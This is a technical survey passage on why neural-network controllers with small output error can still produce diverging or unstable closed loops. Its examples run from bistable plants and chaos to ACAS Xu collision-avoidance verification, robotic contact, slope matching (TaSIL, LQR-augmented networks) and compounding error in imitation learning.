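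The example also works when the controllers' outputs vary with the state. If the plant is dx/dt = u and the controllers return x − x³ + ε/2 and x − x³ − ε/2, the loops are the same as before, but the controllers now determine all of the motion. The situation is similar for a vehicle that heads straight for a post and can pass it on either side.

A stronger objection is that the example depends on a special starting point. The ridge lies at about −ε/2 with the first controller and about +ε/2 with the second. The loops end in different valleys only if they start between those two points, an interval about ε wide. Bringing the controllers closer together therefore leaves fewer starting states that separate the loops, but it doesn't reduce the distance between where those loops end. If the loops always start well away from the ridge, a small ε may be enough to keep them close. For a guarantee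 that covers every start in a region containing the ridge, the best possible bound on the distance is about 2.

### An offset that defeats a stabilising controller

The next example has only one resting point, and the first controller brings every state to it. The plant is dx/dt = u, and the controller returns

K₁(x) = −x·exp(−x²).

The output is negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative, so the state always moves towards 0. The controller is also smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. However, its pull is very weak far from 0. The pull falls from a maximum of about 0.43 at x ≈ 0.71 to less than 0.008 at x = 2.4.

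Let the second controller return K₁(x) + ε. If ε is 0.01, the offset is stronger than the pull towards 0 at every state above about 2.34. Starting from 2.4, the first loop takes about 35 time units to bring the state below 1, then continues towards 0. The second loop keeps moving the state away from 0, slowly at first and eventually at nearly 0.01 per time unit. Starting from 1, however, the second loop settles at about 0.01, so a test that used only starting states this close to 0 would not reveal the divergence.

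Making the controllers closer moves the escape point outward, but very slowly. If ε is a millionth, states above about 3.9 still escape. Since every positive ε has an escape point, no positive ε keeps the divergence bounded from every starting state.

A network with three tanh units behaves the same way. Its output, tanh(x+1) + tanh(x−1) − 2·tanh(x), also pulls every state towards 0 and approaches zero far from it. A ReLU network cannot do this, because its outermost linear pieces extend to infinity. If a ReLU network pulls every state back, its pull beyond some point stays above a positive number c, and an offset smaller than c cannot send the state to infinity. But c differs between networks and can be arbitrarily small, so still no single ε works for all such networks.

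*Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) gives a similar example, the system dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) + u. An arbitrarily small constant input also sends this system's state to infinity if its initial value is large enough. For an input of 0.01, that means an initial value above about 100.

#### Escape in a finite time

When the plant responds more strongly to control at large states, the second loop can diverge much faster. Suppose dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)·u. With u = 0, every state decays to 0. With u = 0.01 and a start at 200, the x² term dominates, and the state becomes infinite after about 0.7 time units. No Lipschitz constant covers all states of this plant, so the guarantee for a fixed duration does not apply over the whole state space.

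*Stability and stabilization* shows that a different feedback can make loops of this kind far more tolerant. A −x³ term added to the feedback outweighs (x² + 1)·u at large x for any bounded u. Two controllers that both stabilise the undisturbed plant can therefore differ greatly in how much output error they tolerate.

#### An output difference that fades

The loops can move apart even if the difference between the controllers' outputs dies away. Teel and Hespanha (2004) showed in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity* that this can happen even under a strong form of stability, global exponential stability (GES). In a GES system, the distance to the target falls from every start at least as fast as a fixed multiple of a decaying exponential.

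Their discrete-time example has a state with two components:

x₁(t+1) = h(x₁·x₂)·x₁ and x₂(t+1) = u.

Here h is a continuous function with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2, and its absolute value never exceeds 2. If the controller always returns 0, then x₂ is 0 after one step and x₁ is 0 after two.

Teel and Hespanha then add an outside disturbance that halves at each step, but a second controller can produce the same signal. It returns half of x₂, limited to the range from −ε to ε. A few ReLU units can compute this, and the output is never more than ε from the first controller's. If the system starts at x₁ = 1/(2ε) and x₂ = 2ε, the product is 1. At the next step x₁ has doubled and x₂ has halved, so the product is still 1 and this repeats at every step.

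With ε = 0.0005, both loops start at x₁ = 1,000 and x₂ = 0.001. After ten steps, x₁ is 0 in the first loop and 1,024,000 in the second. By then the two controllers' outputs at the second loop's state differ by less than a millionth.

This plant has no global Lipschitz constant, because when x₁ is very large, a tiny change in x₂ can change h(x₁·x₂) completely. Teel and Hespanha cite a result that rules out such an escape if the system is exponentially stable and has a global Lipschitz constant, and the added disturbance decays exponentially. The result doesn't cover the loop with the controller −x·exp(−x²) either. That loop has a global Lipschitz constant but is not exponentially stable, because its pull toward zero weakens far from zero.

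Sontag's *A remark on the converging-input converging-state property* shows that, under a fading disturbance, a trajectory still converges to the target if it stays bounded and lies in the set of states from which the undisturbed loop converges. So if the difference between two controllers' outputs fades, and the first loop converges to the target, the second can miss it only if its state grows without bound or leaves that set.

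Engineers may doubt that they will meet Teel and Hespanha's example in practice. Astolfi (2007), in *A remark on an example by Teel-Hespanha with applications to cascaded systems*, argued that the instability may be non-generic, meaning that it occurs only in exceptional circumstances, and that simulations may not detect it. In the discrete example, whether the instability is non-generic depends on h. If h lies between 0 and 2 and reaches 2 only at 1, a start with a product slightly below 1 eventually returns to 0. If h equals 2 over a whole interval around 1, every start with a small x₂ and a product in that interval escapes. Such starts are hard to find by simulation, which is a reason to be cautious about simulation whichever form h takes.

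### Basin boundaries and chaos

The basin of a resting point is the set of starting states from which the loop settles there. In the two-valley plant, the ridge at x = 0 is the boundary between two basins. Replacing the controller with a close one usually moves this boundary slightly, and the two controllers then bring the plant to different resting points from any starting state between the old and new boundaries.

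The number of starting states at risk depends on the shape of the boundary. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) describes a test in which Grebogi and colleagues draw a ball of small radius r around each of many starting states and count the balls that contain states from more than one basin. The fraction of such balls is roughly proportional to r^α, where α is the dimension of the state space minus the dimension of the boundary. In a plane with a smooth boundary line, α is 1, so halving r roughly halves the fraction.

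Some boundaries are fractal, with folds at every scale. For one two-dimensional map in the review, the boundary has a dimension of 1.8, so α is only 0.2, and reducing r a thousandfold reduces the fraction only by a factor of four. The test measures uncertainty about the starting state, not about the controller, but the two are related. If two controllers differed only at the starting state, their loops would be in slightly different states after one step and would follow the same dynamics from then on. When the controllers differ at every step, the fraction is only a rough guide.

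A loop can also diverge from a close copy without settling anywhere. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) explains that the usual sign of chaos is that small differences in the starting state lead to large differences later.

A very small network can produce such a loop. Let the plant be x(t+1) = u(t), so that the next state is whatever the controller returns, and let

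K₁(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Between 0 and 1, this function rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 on the left half and falls back to 0 with slope −2 on the right half. The gap between two states therefore doubles at each step as long as both are in the same half. Let the second controller return (1 − ε)·K₁(x), where ε is one millionth. Its output differs from K₁(x) by at most ε on this region.

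From a start at 0.3, the first loop goes to 0.6 and then alternates between 0.8 and 0.4. After ten steps, the second loop is within 0.0002 of it. After 20 steps, the first loop is at 0.8 and the second is at about 0.61. Neither state leaves the range 0 to 1, so the divergence cannot exceed 1, but the first loop's state soon becomes almost useless for predicting the second's.

In this example, neither the plant nor the controller is chaotic on its own. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports something similar for a mathematical model of nerve cells, in which neurons that are not chaotic individually become chaotic when coupled, and the coupled system can have fractal basin boundaries. Inspecting the controller alone may therefore fail to reveal chaos in the loop.

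### Ties between discrete actions

Two networks with ε-close scores can choose different actions when the top two scores are nearly tied. Their control inputs then differ by as much as those two actions do.

A cart moves one unit left or right at each step, in whichever direction its network scores higher. Two networks both give "left" a score of 0. At position x, the first gives "right" a score of x + ε/2 and the second gives it x − ε/2, so their scores never differ by more than ε. Starting from x = 0, the first network moves its cart right to 1, where right has an even larger lead, so the cart keeps going right. The second network's cart goes left and keeps going left. After t steps the carts are 2t apart for any ε > 0. A smaller ε delayed the separation in the two-valley plant, but here the carts are 2 apart after the first step.

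Whether a tie has lasting effects depends on what the loop does after the two actions. Here the tie sends the carts to 1 and −1. If both networks then select the action that leads back to 0, the carts return there at the next step and repeat this pattern, so they are never more than 2 apart.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. If one version of the system orders a strong left turn and another a strong right turn, the two headings are 60 degrees apart after ten seconds. The previous advisory is also an input to the system. In the version with 45 small networks, it helps determine which network runs next, so resolving a single tie differently can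 change the network used for the next decision.

#### Scores and advisories

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found that the best and second-best advisories in the original lookup table have similar scores in many states. When they trained a network to minimise the ordinary squared error in the scores, it matched the table's advisory in only 72 to 74 percent of the states where the table calls for a turn. Agreement rose to between 90 and 94 percent when they gave a heavier penalty to errors that underestimated the best advisory's score or overestimated the others.

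The resulting large network had a root-mean-square score error of 0.923, while the table's scores had a standard deviation of about 18. It still chose a different advisory from the table in 2 percent of all states. The score error is an average rather than a uniform bound ε, but these figures show that a network can match the scores closely and still choose different actions.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 smaller networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 percent of the states where it returns "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it returns a turn. Most states need no turn, so the overall agreement rate can be high even if the networks are often wrong where a turn is needed, which is where errors matter most.

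The lower figures may overstate the networks' errors. Boniol and colleagues used five tables with nearly 90 million states each, but the table that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million states in total, so some of the disagreement may come from a different version of the table. Boniol and colleagues also do not say whether they tested each network only on the range of vertical-separation times it was trained for.

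#### The same encounters with table and network

Julian and colleagues also ran the table and the networks in the same sets of simulated encounters. In the first set, of 1.5 million, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 0.000155 with the table and 0.000127 with the large network. They later changed the table and simulated 10 million encounters. The probability was 0.000147 with the new table and about 25 percent higher, 0.000185, with the first array of 45 small networks. Two improvements in training lowered the small networks' probability to 0.000145.

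These averages do not show how outcomes differed in individual encounters, where diverging from the table sometimes helped. In one encounter, the network avoided a near collision by turning the aircraft in the opposite direction to the table. In another, it avoided one by issuing an alert seven seconds earlier than the table. The first array must also have had near collisions that the table avoided, because it had more in total over the same encounters. Julian and colleagues attribute some of the network's successes to smoother behaviour between the table's grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry.

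#### Bak and Tran's closed-loop verification

Most verification work on these networks has examined a single decision at a time, such as whether the network orders a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The system should avoid every collision under these favourable conditions.

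The researchers worked backwards from collisions, dividing all unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million parts. For each part, they calculated which earlier states could lead there under the advisories the networks would give. To make this feasible, they rounded each state to a grid before passing it to a network. If the search reached a state in which the aircraft were still outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, they had found an encounter that leads to a collision. They then replayed that encounter on the original networks without rounding.

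The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one encounter, a slow ownship started turning as soon as a fast intruder came within range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship had already cleared its path, but the system ordered a right turn that brought the ownship back into it. The aircraft were about 250 feet apart 54 seconds after the first turn order. From the positions and speeds in the published trace, we can calculate that they would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if both had flown straight.

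Bak and Tran identify the way the system encodes angles as a likely cause of a third collision. The angle to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so when an intruder passes directly behind the ownship, the network's input jumps from one end of the range to the other even though the aircraft have barely moved. In this encounter, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right exactly when the input jumped, a few seconds before the collision.

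Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were losing vertical separation, the average was 0.07. None of the random collisions involved an ownship faster than about 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

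The system does better when the ownship is fast. For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the version with rounded inputs safe, but this does not prove the original version safe. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues had verified the networks in ten chosen encounters and found them all safe. This is compatible with Bak and Tran's results, because ten encounters with small sets of starting positions cover very little of the operating range.

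Bak and Tran did not replay their collisions with the original lookup tables, so their results prove that the loop can fail with the networks, but not that the tables would have avoided the same collisions. The slow ownship that turned at the edge of the system's range might well have collided under the tables too. The turn back into the intruder's path looks more like a compression error, but only a replay could show whether it was one. We also cannot assume that the tables are always right. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that earlier researchers had proved for some of the networks, and four of them fail on at least one of the five tables.

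#### Making the actions agree

If two controllers choose the same action in every state that the loop visits, the loops are identical even if the controllers' scores differ. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* to correct networks for simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system. They compare the network's advisory with the table's at every grid point and store the table's entry wherever the two differ. In flight, the system first checks for a stored entry and runs the network only if there is none. In their best configurations, the network matches the table at 97 percent or more of the grid points, so the set of stored entries can be small.

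This is a much better remedy for ties than reducing the score error, because no score error above zero rules out every reversal. But the comparison covers only grid points, so the guarantee extends to the states between them only if the system first rounds each state to the grid. Boniol and colleagues use no network and instead store the table's advisories exactly, as a diagram of yes-or-no decisions that takes up less than 3 megabytes per table instead of 944. The diagram does not keep the scores, which the system needs to handle several intruders at once.

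### Contact in robotics

Discrete actions make the controller discontinuous. When a robot makes contact with objects, the plant can be discontinuous even if both controllers are smooth and ε-close in the force or position they command.

Suppose a robot pushes a 1-kilogram block across a table. The block needs a push of 10 newtons to start moving, but once it slides, friction resists with only 8. One controller pushes with 9.99 newtons and the other with 10.01. The first never moves the block, while the second accelerates it at about 2 metres per second squared and moves it about a metre in one second. Making the two pushes even closer still leaves the outcomes about a metre apart after one second, as long as one push is below 10 newtons and the other above.

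Inserting a peg into a hole has the same structure. If one controller positions the peg just inside the rim and another positions it just outside, the peg drops in under the first and stays on top under the second. The depth of the hole determines the difference in height, however close the two commanded positions are.

The plant's sensitivity to control, L_u, is infinite at such a threshold, so the growth formula gives no bound even for one step. If the first controller pushes with 9 newtons, any second controller within 0.5 newtons of it also leaves the block in place. But no single ε guarantees, for every push the first controller might make, that both controllers will move the block or both will leave it in place.

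Friction can also make it hard to predict where a moving object stops. *Friction Causing Unpredictability* (2015) studies a particle that can come to rest in either of two wells, a much simpler system than a robot. Adding friction can fold the boundary between the two wells' basins so finely that a small uncertainty in the starting state makes the final well unpredictable. This can happen even if the boundary is not fractal, as long as the uncertainty is larger than the spacing between the folds.

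## Controllers close in value but different in slope

Two loops can stay close forever even though one settles at the target and the other never does. Whether a loop settles depends on how steeply the controller's output changes near the target, which ε-closeness does not bound.

### Slope and stability at the target

Suppose the loop can rest at a target x = 0. Near the target, let a be the plant's sensitivity to the state and b its sensitivity to the control input, both with their signs. A small deviation x changes the controller's output by about K′(0)·x, where K′(0) is the controller's slope at the target. The next deviation is therefore about

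(a + b·K′(0))·x.

Small deviations shrink and the target is stable if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, but the deviations grow if the factor is above 1 or below −1.

With several state variables, the closed loop's slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, and its eigenvalues replace the single factor. The target is stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1 in a loop that runs in steps, or a negative real part in continuous time.

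A wrong slope near the target barely changes the measured output error. If a controller's output is right at the target but its slope there is wrong by 1, its output 0.001 away from the target is wrong by only about 0.001. An error that small adds almost nothing to an average over a region, but the wrong slope can make the target unstable.

### A ripple that prevents convergence

On the plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) from the earlier example, the controller K₁(x) = −0.7x halves the state at each step. Let the second controller now be

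K₂(x) = −0.7x + 0.01·sin(100x).

The two controllers' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the ripple has a slope of 0.01 × 100 = 1 at zero. This raises the loop's slope there from 0.5 to 1.5, which makes the target unstable.

When the state starts at 0.0001, the first loop brings it to about 0.0000001 after ten steps. The second loop moves it away from the target, to 0.0056 after ten steps and 0.0185 after fifteen, and it settles at about 0.019. If the state starts on the other side of zero, the second loop takes it to −0.019.

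As in the earlier example, two loops that start from the same state stay within 2ε of each other, which is 0.02 here. The second loop no longer converges to the target, but it still converges to a small region around it, a property called practical stability. A proof that the state stays within certain limits may still hold for the second loop, but a proof that the state reaches the target does not.

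A permanent error of 0.019 may be harmless in some applications, but a ripple in the controller can also keep the machinery moving. With K₂(x) = −0.7x − 0.01·sin(200x), the loop's slope at zero is −1.5, and the state ends up alternating between about 0.0064 and −0.0064. The command changes sign at every step, which could wear out a valve or a gear.

Making the controllers closer in value does not restore stability at the target. The ripple ε·sin(x/ε) has a slope of 1 at zero for every ε, so the loop's slope there remains 1.5. The final resting points lie about 1.9ε from the target, so a smaller ε only brings them closer to it.

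Some slope errors are harmless or even helpful. The ripple −0.01·sin(50x) reduces the loop's slope at zero from 0.5 to 0, so small deviations vanish almost at once. In this loop, small deviations die out for any slope error between −1.5 and 0.5, as long as the controller's output at the target is correct.

### When closeness limits the slope

A ripple can be both small and steep only if it bends sharply. If there is a limit on how sharply the difference between two controllers can bend, output closeness does limit their slope difference. Let g(x) = K₂(x) − K₁(x), and suppose that |g| is at most ε and its second derivative is at most M in absolute value on the whole line. The Landau–Hadamard inequality, which *Inequalities for the derivatives* lists among the known results, then gives

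|g′(x)| ≤ √(2εM).

To prove this, suppose g has a positive slope s at some point. The slope can fall by at most M per unit of distance, so it stays positive for at least s/M on each side. Over that stretch g rises by at least s²/M. Since g always lies between −ε and ε, it cannot rise by more than 2ε, so s² ≤ 2εM. The same argument works for a negative slope.

For the first ripple, ε is 0.01 and M is 100, so the inequality limits the slope difference to about 1.41. The actual difference is 1. With the same M, guaranteeing a slope difference below 0.5 requires ε below 0.00125. The bound is proportional to the square root of ε, so reducing it tenfold requires reducing ε a hundredfold.

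A controller operates on a limited region, not the whole line. At the end of a half-line, the argument can use points on only one side, and the bound rises to 2√(εM). *Autour d'un problème extrémal étudié par Edmund Landau* (2020) shows that the smaller whole-line bound still holds inside a finite interval, at points at least √(2ε/M) from both ends. It also gives a finer bound on the slope difference at x, √(2M(ε − |g(x)|)). The slope difference can therefore reach the whole-line bound only where the two outputs agree exactly, as they do at the target in the ripple example.

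#### Why ReLU networks escape the inequality

*Functions of bounded variation, the derivative of the one dimensional maximal function* states the inequality for functions whose derivative is absolutely continuous and so has no jumps. The slope of a ReLU network jumps where two linear pieces meet, so no finite M exists and the inequality gives no bound.

Two extra ReLU units are enough to destabilise the target. Let

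K₂(x) = −0.7x + ReLU(x + ε) − ReLU(x − ε) − ε.

The added part equals x between −ε and ε, and stays at −ε below that range and at ε above it. The outputs therefore differ by at most ε, but the loop's slope at zero is again 1.5. Nearby states move away from the target and settle at 2ε or −2ε.

For ReLU networks, calculating the slope difference directly is better. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) considers networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller solves an optimisation problem at every step. It computes the largest output error and the error's local Lipschitz constant exactly, using mixed-integer optimisation, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The two values can be used together to certify the stability and performance of the loop the network controls. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast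 and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) applies a similar calculation to uncertain linear plants.

If the two controllers in the scalar example agree at the target and their difference has Lipschitz constant ℓ, the second loop multiplies deviations from the target by at most 0.5 + ℓ. It therefore converges to the target whenever ℓ is below 0.5, even if the controllers have kinks.

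### Accurate networks that failed to stabilise

Such failures also occur in networks not designed to fail. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) trained networks to imitate optimal controllers and tested the resulting loops. The plant, represented with 64 state variables and two control inputs, was a variant of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, that is unstable without control. The task was to bring the state to zero while minimizing a total penalty that grows with the square of both the state and the control input.

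The training data were optimal trajectories computed from random starting states, in sets of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. Each network had five hidden layers of 32 units. For each set size, the training was repeated ten times with new trajectories and new initial weights. The average and largest output errors were then measured on 66,060 states from 400 further trajectories.

For each trained network, local stability was checked by calculating the eigenvalues of the loop's Jacobian at its resting point near the target. Each loop was also simulated from the same 100 starting states at the edge of the training region. Standard networks were locally stable only when their test accuracy was high, and some very accurate ones still failed in the simulations. One loop followed the optimal trajectory closely until about time 15 and then became unstable.

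Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues say that "a surprisingly large fraction" of the networks failed despite good test accuracy. They plot each network's result but give no failure rate, so the experiment is better evidence that accurate networks can fail than of how often they do.

A second study, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2022), added a simulated fixed-wing drone with 13 state variables. The controller had to restore level flight at a chosen altitude and course by setting the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder. The drone started up to 150 metres too high or too low, and could start upside down. The researchers trained ten networks of each type on each of four data sets, which contained 32 to 256 trajectories. Here the test error was the average output error divided by the largest optimal control input.

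Most standard networks, including well-trained ones, did not stabilise the drone at its target. Their control loops often had a resting point far from the target, so even a stable loop could leave the drone with a permanent error in altitude, course or attitude. An error in the network's output at the target can cause this offset even if the slope is correct.

#### Building the right slope into the network

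A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller u = ū − G·(x − x̄), where x̄ is the target state, ū is the control input that holds the plant there, and G is a matrix of gains. Engineers calculate G by approximating the plant as linear near the target and minimising a quadratic cost. The LQR stabilises the target locally, but on a nonlinear plant it may perform badly further away.

In 2021, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues added a network N to this controller and subtracted the network's value at the target. Leaving aside the limits on the control input, the result is

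u = ū − G·(x − x̄) + N(x) − N(x̄).

At x = x̄ the output is ū, so the target is an equilibrium of the closed loop. But the output's slope there is −G + N′(x̄), which is close to −G only if N′(x̄) is small.

Their 2022 version also subtracts N′(x̄)·(x − x̄). The slope at x̄ is then exactly −G whatever the network's weights are, so even a poorly trained network gives a locally stable loop. An alternative design multiplies a matrix-valued network by the deviation x − x̄. This has the same effect without calculating N′(x̄) during training, but it needs more weights. The researchers proved that both designs can still approximate the optimal controller to any desired accuracy.

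In the 2021 simulations, all the networks built with the correct resting point and an LQR term stabilised the fluid-flow plant, even those with very low test accuracy. In 2022, the designs with an exact slope also stabilised it, with test errors similar to those of standard networks. On the drone, the improved designs still failed from some starting states, but they did clearly better than standard networks and recovered from some states where the LQR alone failed. In one example flight, the LQR's objective value was 36.44 percent above the optimum, and the combined controller's was 0.95 percent above it.

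The correct slope at the target probably explains only part of the improvement. In 2021, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues also tried a design that always had the correct resting point and was locally stable in practice, but over a large region it performed no better than a plain network. The LQR term in the successful designs may therefore also help by giving a reasonable output some distance from the target, so that the network has less to correct there.

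#### Their lemma on the final error

The 2021 paper also proves that a small enough output error keeps the state x near the target, whatever the slope. The lemma assumes that the optimal loop converges exponentially to the target and has a Lipschitz Jacobian within a distance r of it. Then there is a Lyapunov function W, a measure of distance from the target that decreases along every trajectory of the optimal loop. With the target at zero, there are positive constants k₁ to k₄ such that W lies between k₁‖x‖² and k₂‖x‖², decreases at a rate of at least k₃‖x‖², and has a gradient of norm at most k₄‖x‖.

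Let δ be the network's largest output error within distance r of the target, L_u the plant's sensitivity to control, and θ any number between 0 and 1. If

δ < (θ·k₃ / (L_u·k₄))·√(k₁/k₂)·r,

then every trajectory that starts within r·√(k₁/k₂) of the target eventually stays within

B = (L_u·k₄ / (θ·k₃))·√(k₂/k₁)·δ.

For a loop that follows dx/dt = −x and has L_u = 1, we can take W = x², which gives k₁ = k₂ = 1 and k₃ = k₄ = 2. The final distance is then at most δ/θ, or about 1.11δ for θ = 0.9. The lemma does not restrict how the state behaves within that distance, so it may rest, oscillate or move irregularly there.

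If a trajectory starts within the lemma's range and still runs away, the network's output error must exceed the threshold somewhere. The measured test error can still be low, because the threshold may be very small, especially if k₁ is much smaller than k₂, or because the test may miss the states where the error is large. For example, if those states occupy a millionth of the volume, 66,060 independent random points would miss them all with a probability of about 94 percent. The actual test points were not independent, because they came from 400 trajectories.

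### Training on slopes as well as values

Building in a fixed slope helps at a single target, but a network can also learn the original controller's slopes throughout its training data. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a general method for training on derivatives as well as values, intended for uses including distillation and network compression.

*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to feedback loops. Its method, Taylor Series Imitation Learning, penalizes differences between the derivatives of the original controller, called the expert, and those of its imitator at states on the expert's trajectories. When the penalty uses only first derivatives, the imitator is trained to match the expert's values and slopes.

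The plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) shows how a bound on the slope difference helps. Under the controller K₁(x) = −0.7x, a persistent output error causes a state error at most twice as large. If, along this loop's trajectory, the two controllers' outputs differ by at most 0.01 and their slopes by at most 0.1, and the second derivative of their difference is at most 1 everywhere, then at a distance ρ from the trajectory their outputs differ by at most 0.01 + 0.1ρ + 0.5ρ². The second loop stays within ρ of the first if twice this amount is no more than ρ. The smallest such ρ is about 0.026. If the bound on the slope difference is 0.5 or more, no ρ satisfies the condition and the argument gives no bound.

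#### Conditions and results

Pfrommer and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They require the expert's loop to be incrementally stable, so that a small disturbance of size e shifts its states by at most γ(e). If γ(e) shrinks faster than e as e approaches zero, matching values is enough. If γ(e) is proportional to e, the imitator must also match slopes, and if γ(e) is proportional to √e, it must match second derivatives as well. Where derivatives are needed, both controllers must be smooth, and the remaining errors must be below thresholds that depend on the loop.

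An experiment tested these predictions on an artificial plant with ten state variables, in which γ(e) was proportional to an adjustable power of e. The theory requires this power to be above 1 when training matches only values, above 1/2 when it also matches slopes, and above 1/3 when it matches second derivatives as well. Performance began to deteriorate at around these powers, as predicted.

The researchers then used the method on simulated walking and running robots. Adding slopes improved learning from few trajectories on all the difficult tasks. Plain imitation with slopes nearly matched or exceeded two established methods, DAgger and DART, which collect extra data on how the expert recovers from errors. However, the expert controllers were ReLU networks, which do not meet the theorem's smoothness condition, so these results support the training method but do not test the theorem.

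In *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to match a model predictive controller's slopes as well as its values. They obtained the slopes by differentiating the conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy. For an inverted pendulum, they trained two small tanh networks on the same 350 grid points, one on values alone and the other on values and slopes. The second network had lower average and maximum errors, a smaller Lipschitz constant and a closed loop closer to the original controller's. Its training also penalized large weights, while the first network's did not, so we cannot attribute the smaller Lipschitz constant to slope matching alone.

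An imitator that matches its expert can still perform badly when the plant changes. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a drone planner with TaSIL on ten trajectories around a circle. The drone followed the circle well in simulation until they added disturbances. An adaptive controller brought it closer to the circle, but it still entered a region marked as unsafe. They kept it out by changing the training to allow for a range of possible states and to penalise predicted entry into that region. They chose the size of this range by experiment, so the simulations do not guarantee safety.

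#### What slope matching costs

The slopes can add a lot of data. The simulated humanoid in Pfrommer and colleagues' experiments has 376 inputs and 17 outputs, so its controller has 6,392 slopes at every state. If the expert is a differentiable network, software can calculate them. Otherwise, one can estimate them by changing each input slightly and querying the expert again, which takes at least 376 extra queries per state. Pfrommer and colleagues found that such estimates worked about as well as exact slopes. However, few human experts could answer so many queries consistently.

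These slopes may contain information that recorded trajectories lack. If every recorded trajectory runs along one line, the data do not show how the expert would respond to a sideways displacement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for certain smooth and stable control systems, no algorithm that learns only from expert trajectories can avoid severe growth of errors. TaSIL's guarantees are consistent with this result because the method also uses the expert's derivatives.

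Controllers that match perfectly at the training states can still differ by a ripple or a kink between those states. How much slope error a loop can tolerate also depends on the loop. An error of 0.1 leaves the loop stable if it raises the loop's slope at the target from 0.5 to 0.6, but makes it unstable if it raises the slope from 0.95 to 1.05. If a model of the plant is available, calculating the eigenvalues of the closed loop at its resting point therefore tests local stability more directly than any measure of the slope error.

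## Closeness measured only on recorded states

Imitation learning trains a controller on the recorded trajectories of an expert controller. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a network to recorded pairs of states and commands, and the network is usually then checked against data from the same recordings. For example, the method in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) begins by cloning an expert driver of a simulated racing car. The researchers set aside a random 20 percent of the expert's data and stopped this stage of training once the network's error on those data had not improved for 20 passes through the training data.

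An error measured on recorded data covers only the states the plant reached under the expert's control. The imitator's first errors take the plant to other states, where nobody has compared the two controllers.

In the heated room, the original thermostat supplies K₁(x) = 2 + 0.5·(20 − x) degrees. From a start at 15 °C the room approaches 20 °C from below, so every recorded temperature is below 20. Suppose an imitator returns

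K₂(x) = 2.1 + 0.5·|x − 20|.

At every recorded temperature, the imitator supplies 0.1 degrees more than the original. Above 20 °C, where there are no recordings, its output rises with temperature instead of falling. The extra heat brings the room to 20.03 °C at the fourth step. From then on, each step multiplies the excess over 20 °C by 1.4 and adds 0.1. The room is at 21.9 °C after ten steps and 31.3 °C after fifteen, where the two outputs differ by 11.4 degrees. If the offset had been 0.1 degrees at all temperatures, the two rooms would have stayed within 0.17 °C of each other.

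Researchers call this growth "compounding error". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines, concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the machine encounters.

### The horizon-squared bound

The classical bound on compounding error, from a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, grows with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in a run. It applies most naturally when the controller picks from a short list of actions. Suppose that at each step, on the expert's own states, the imitator picks a different action from the expert with probability at most p, and that each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1.

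Until the imitator first picks a different action, the two loops are identical. It does so for the first time at step t with a probability of at most p, and after that it can lose at most 1 at each remaining step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

p·(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≤ p·H².

With p = 0.0001 and H = 100, the extra cost is at most 1, out of a possible total of 100. It would be at most 0.01 if each mistake affected only its own step. The cost per step has an upper limit however far the states separate, so the argument does not require the loop to be stable, but it also does not bound the divergence itself.

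The probability p is an average 0/1 loss, which counts an output as wrong unless it equals the expert's exactly. That makes sense for the five ACAS Xu advisories but not for a heater setting or a steering angle. A thermostat that is off by a billionth of a degree at every temperature has a 0/1 loss of 1, so the bound becomes H², which exceeds the largest possible cost. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that a low 0/1 loss is unattainable in general. An algorithm can use n exact samples to learn a function whose slope is at most 1 to an average error of about 1/n, but the expected 0/1 loss is still 1.

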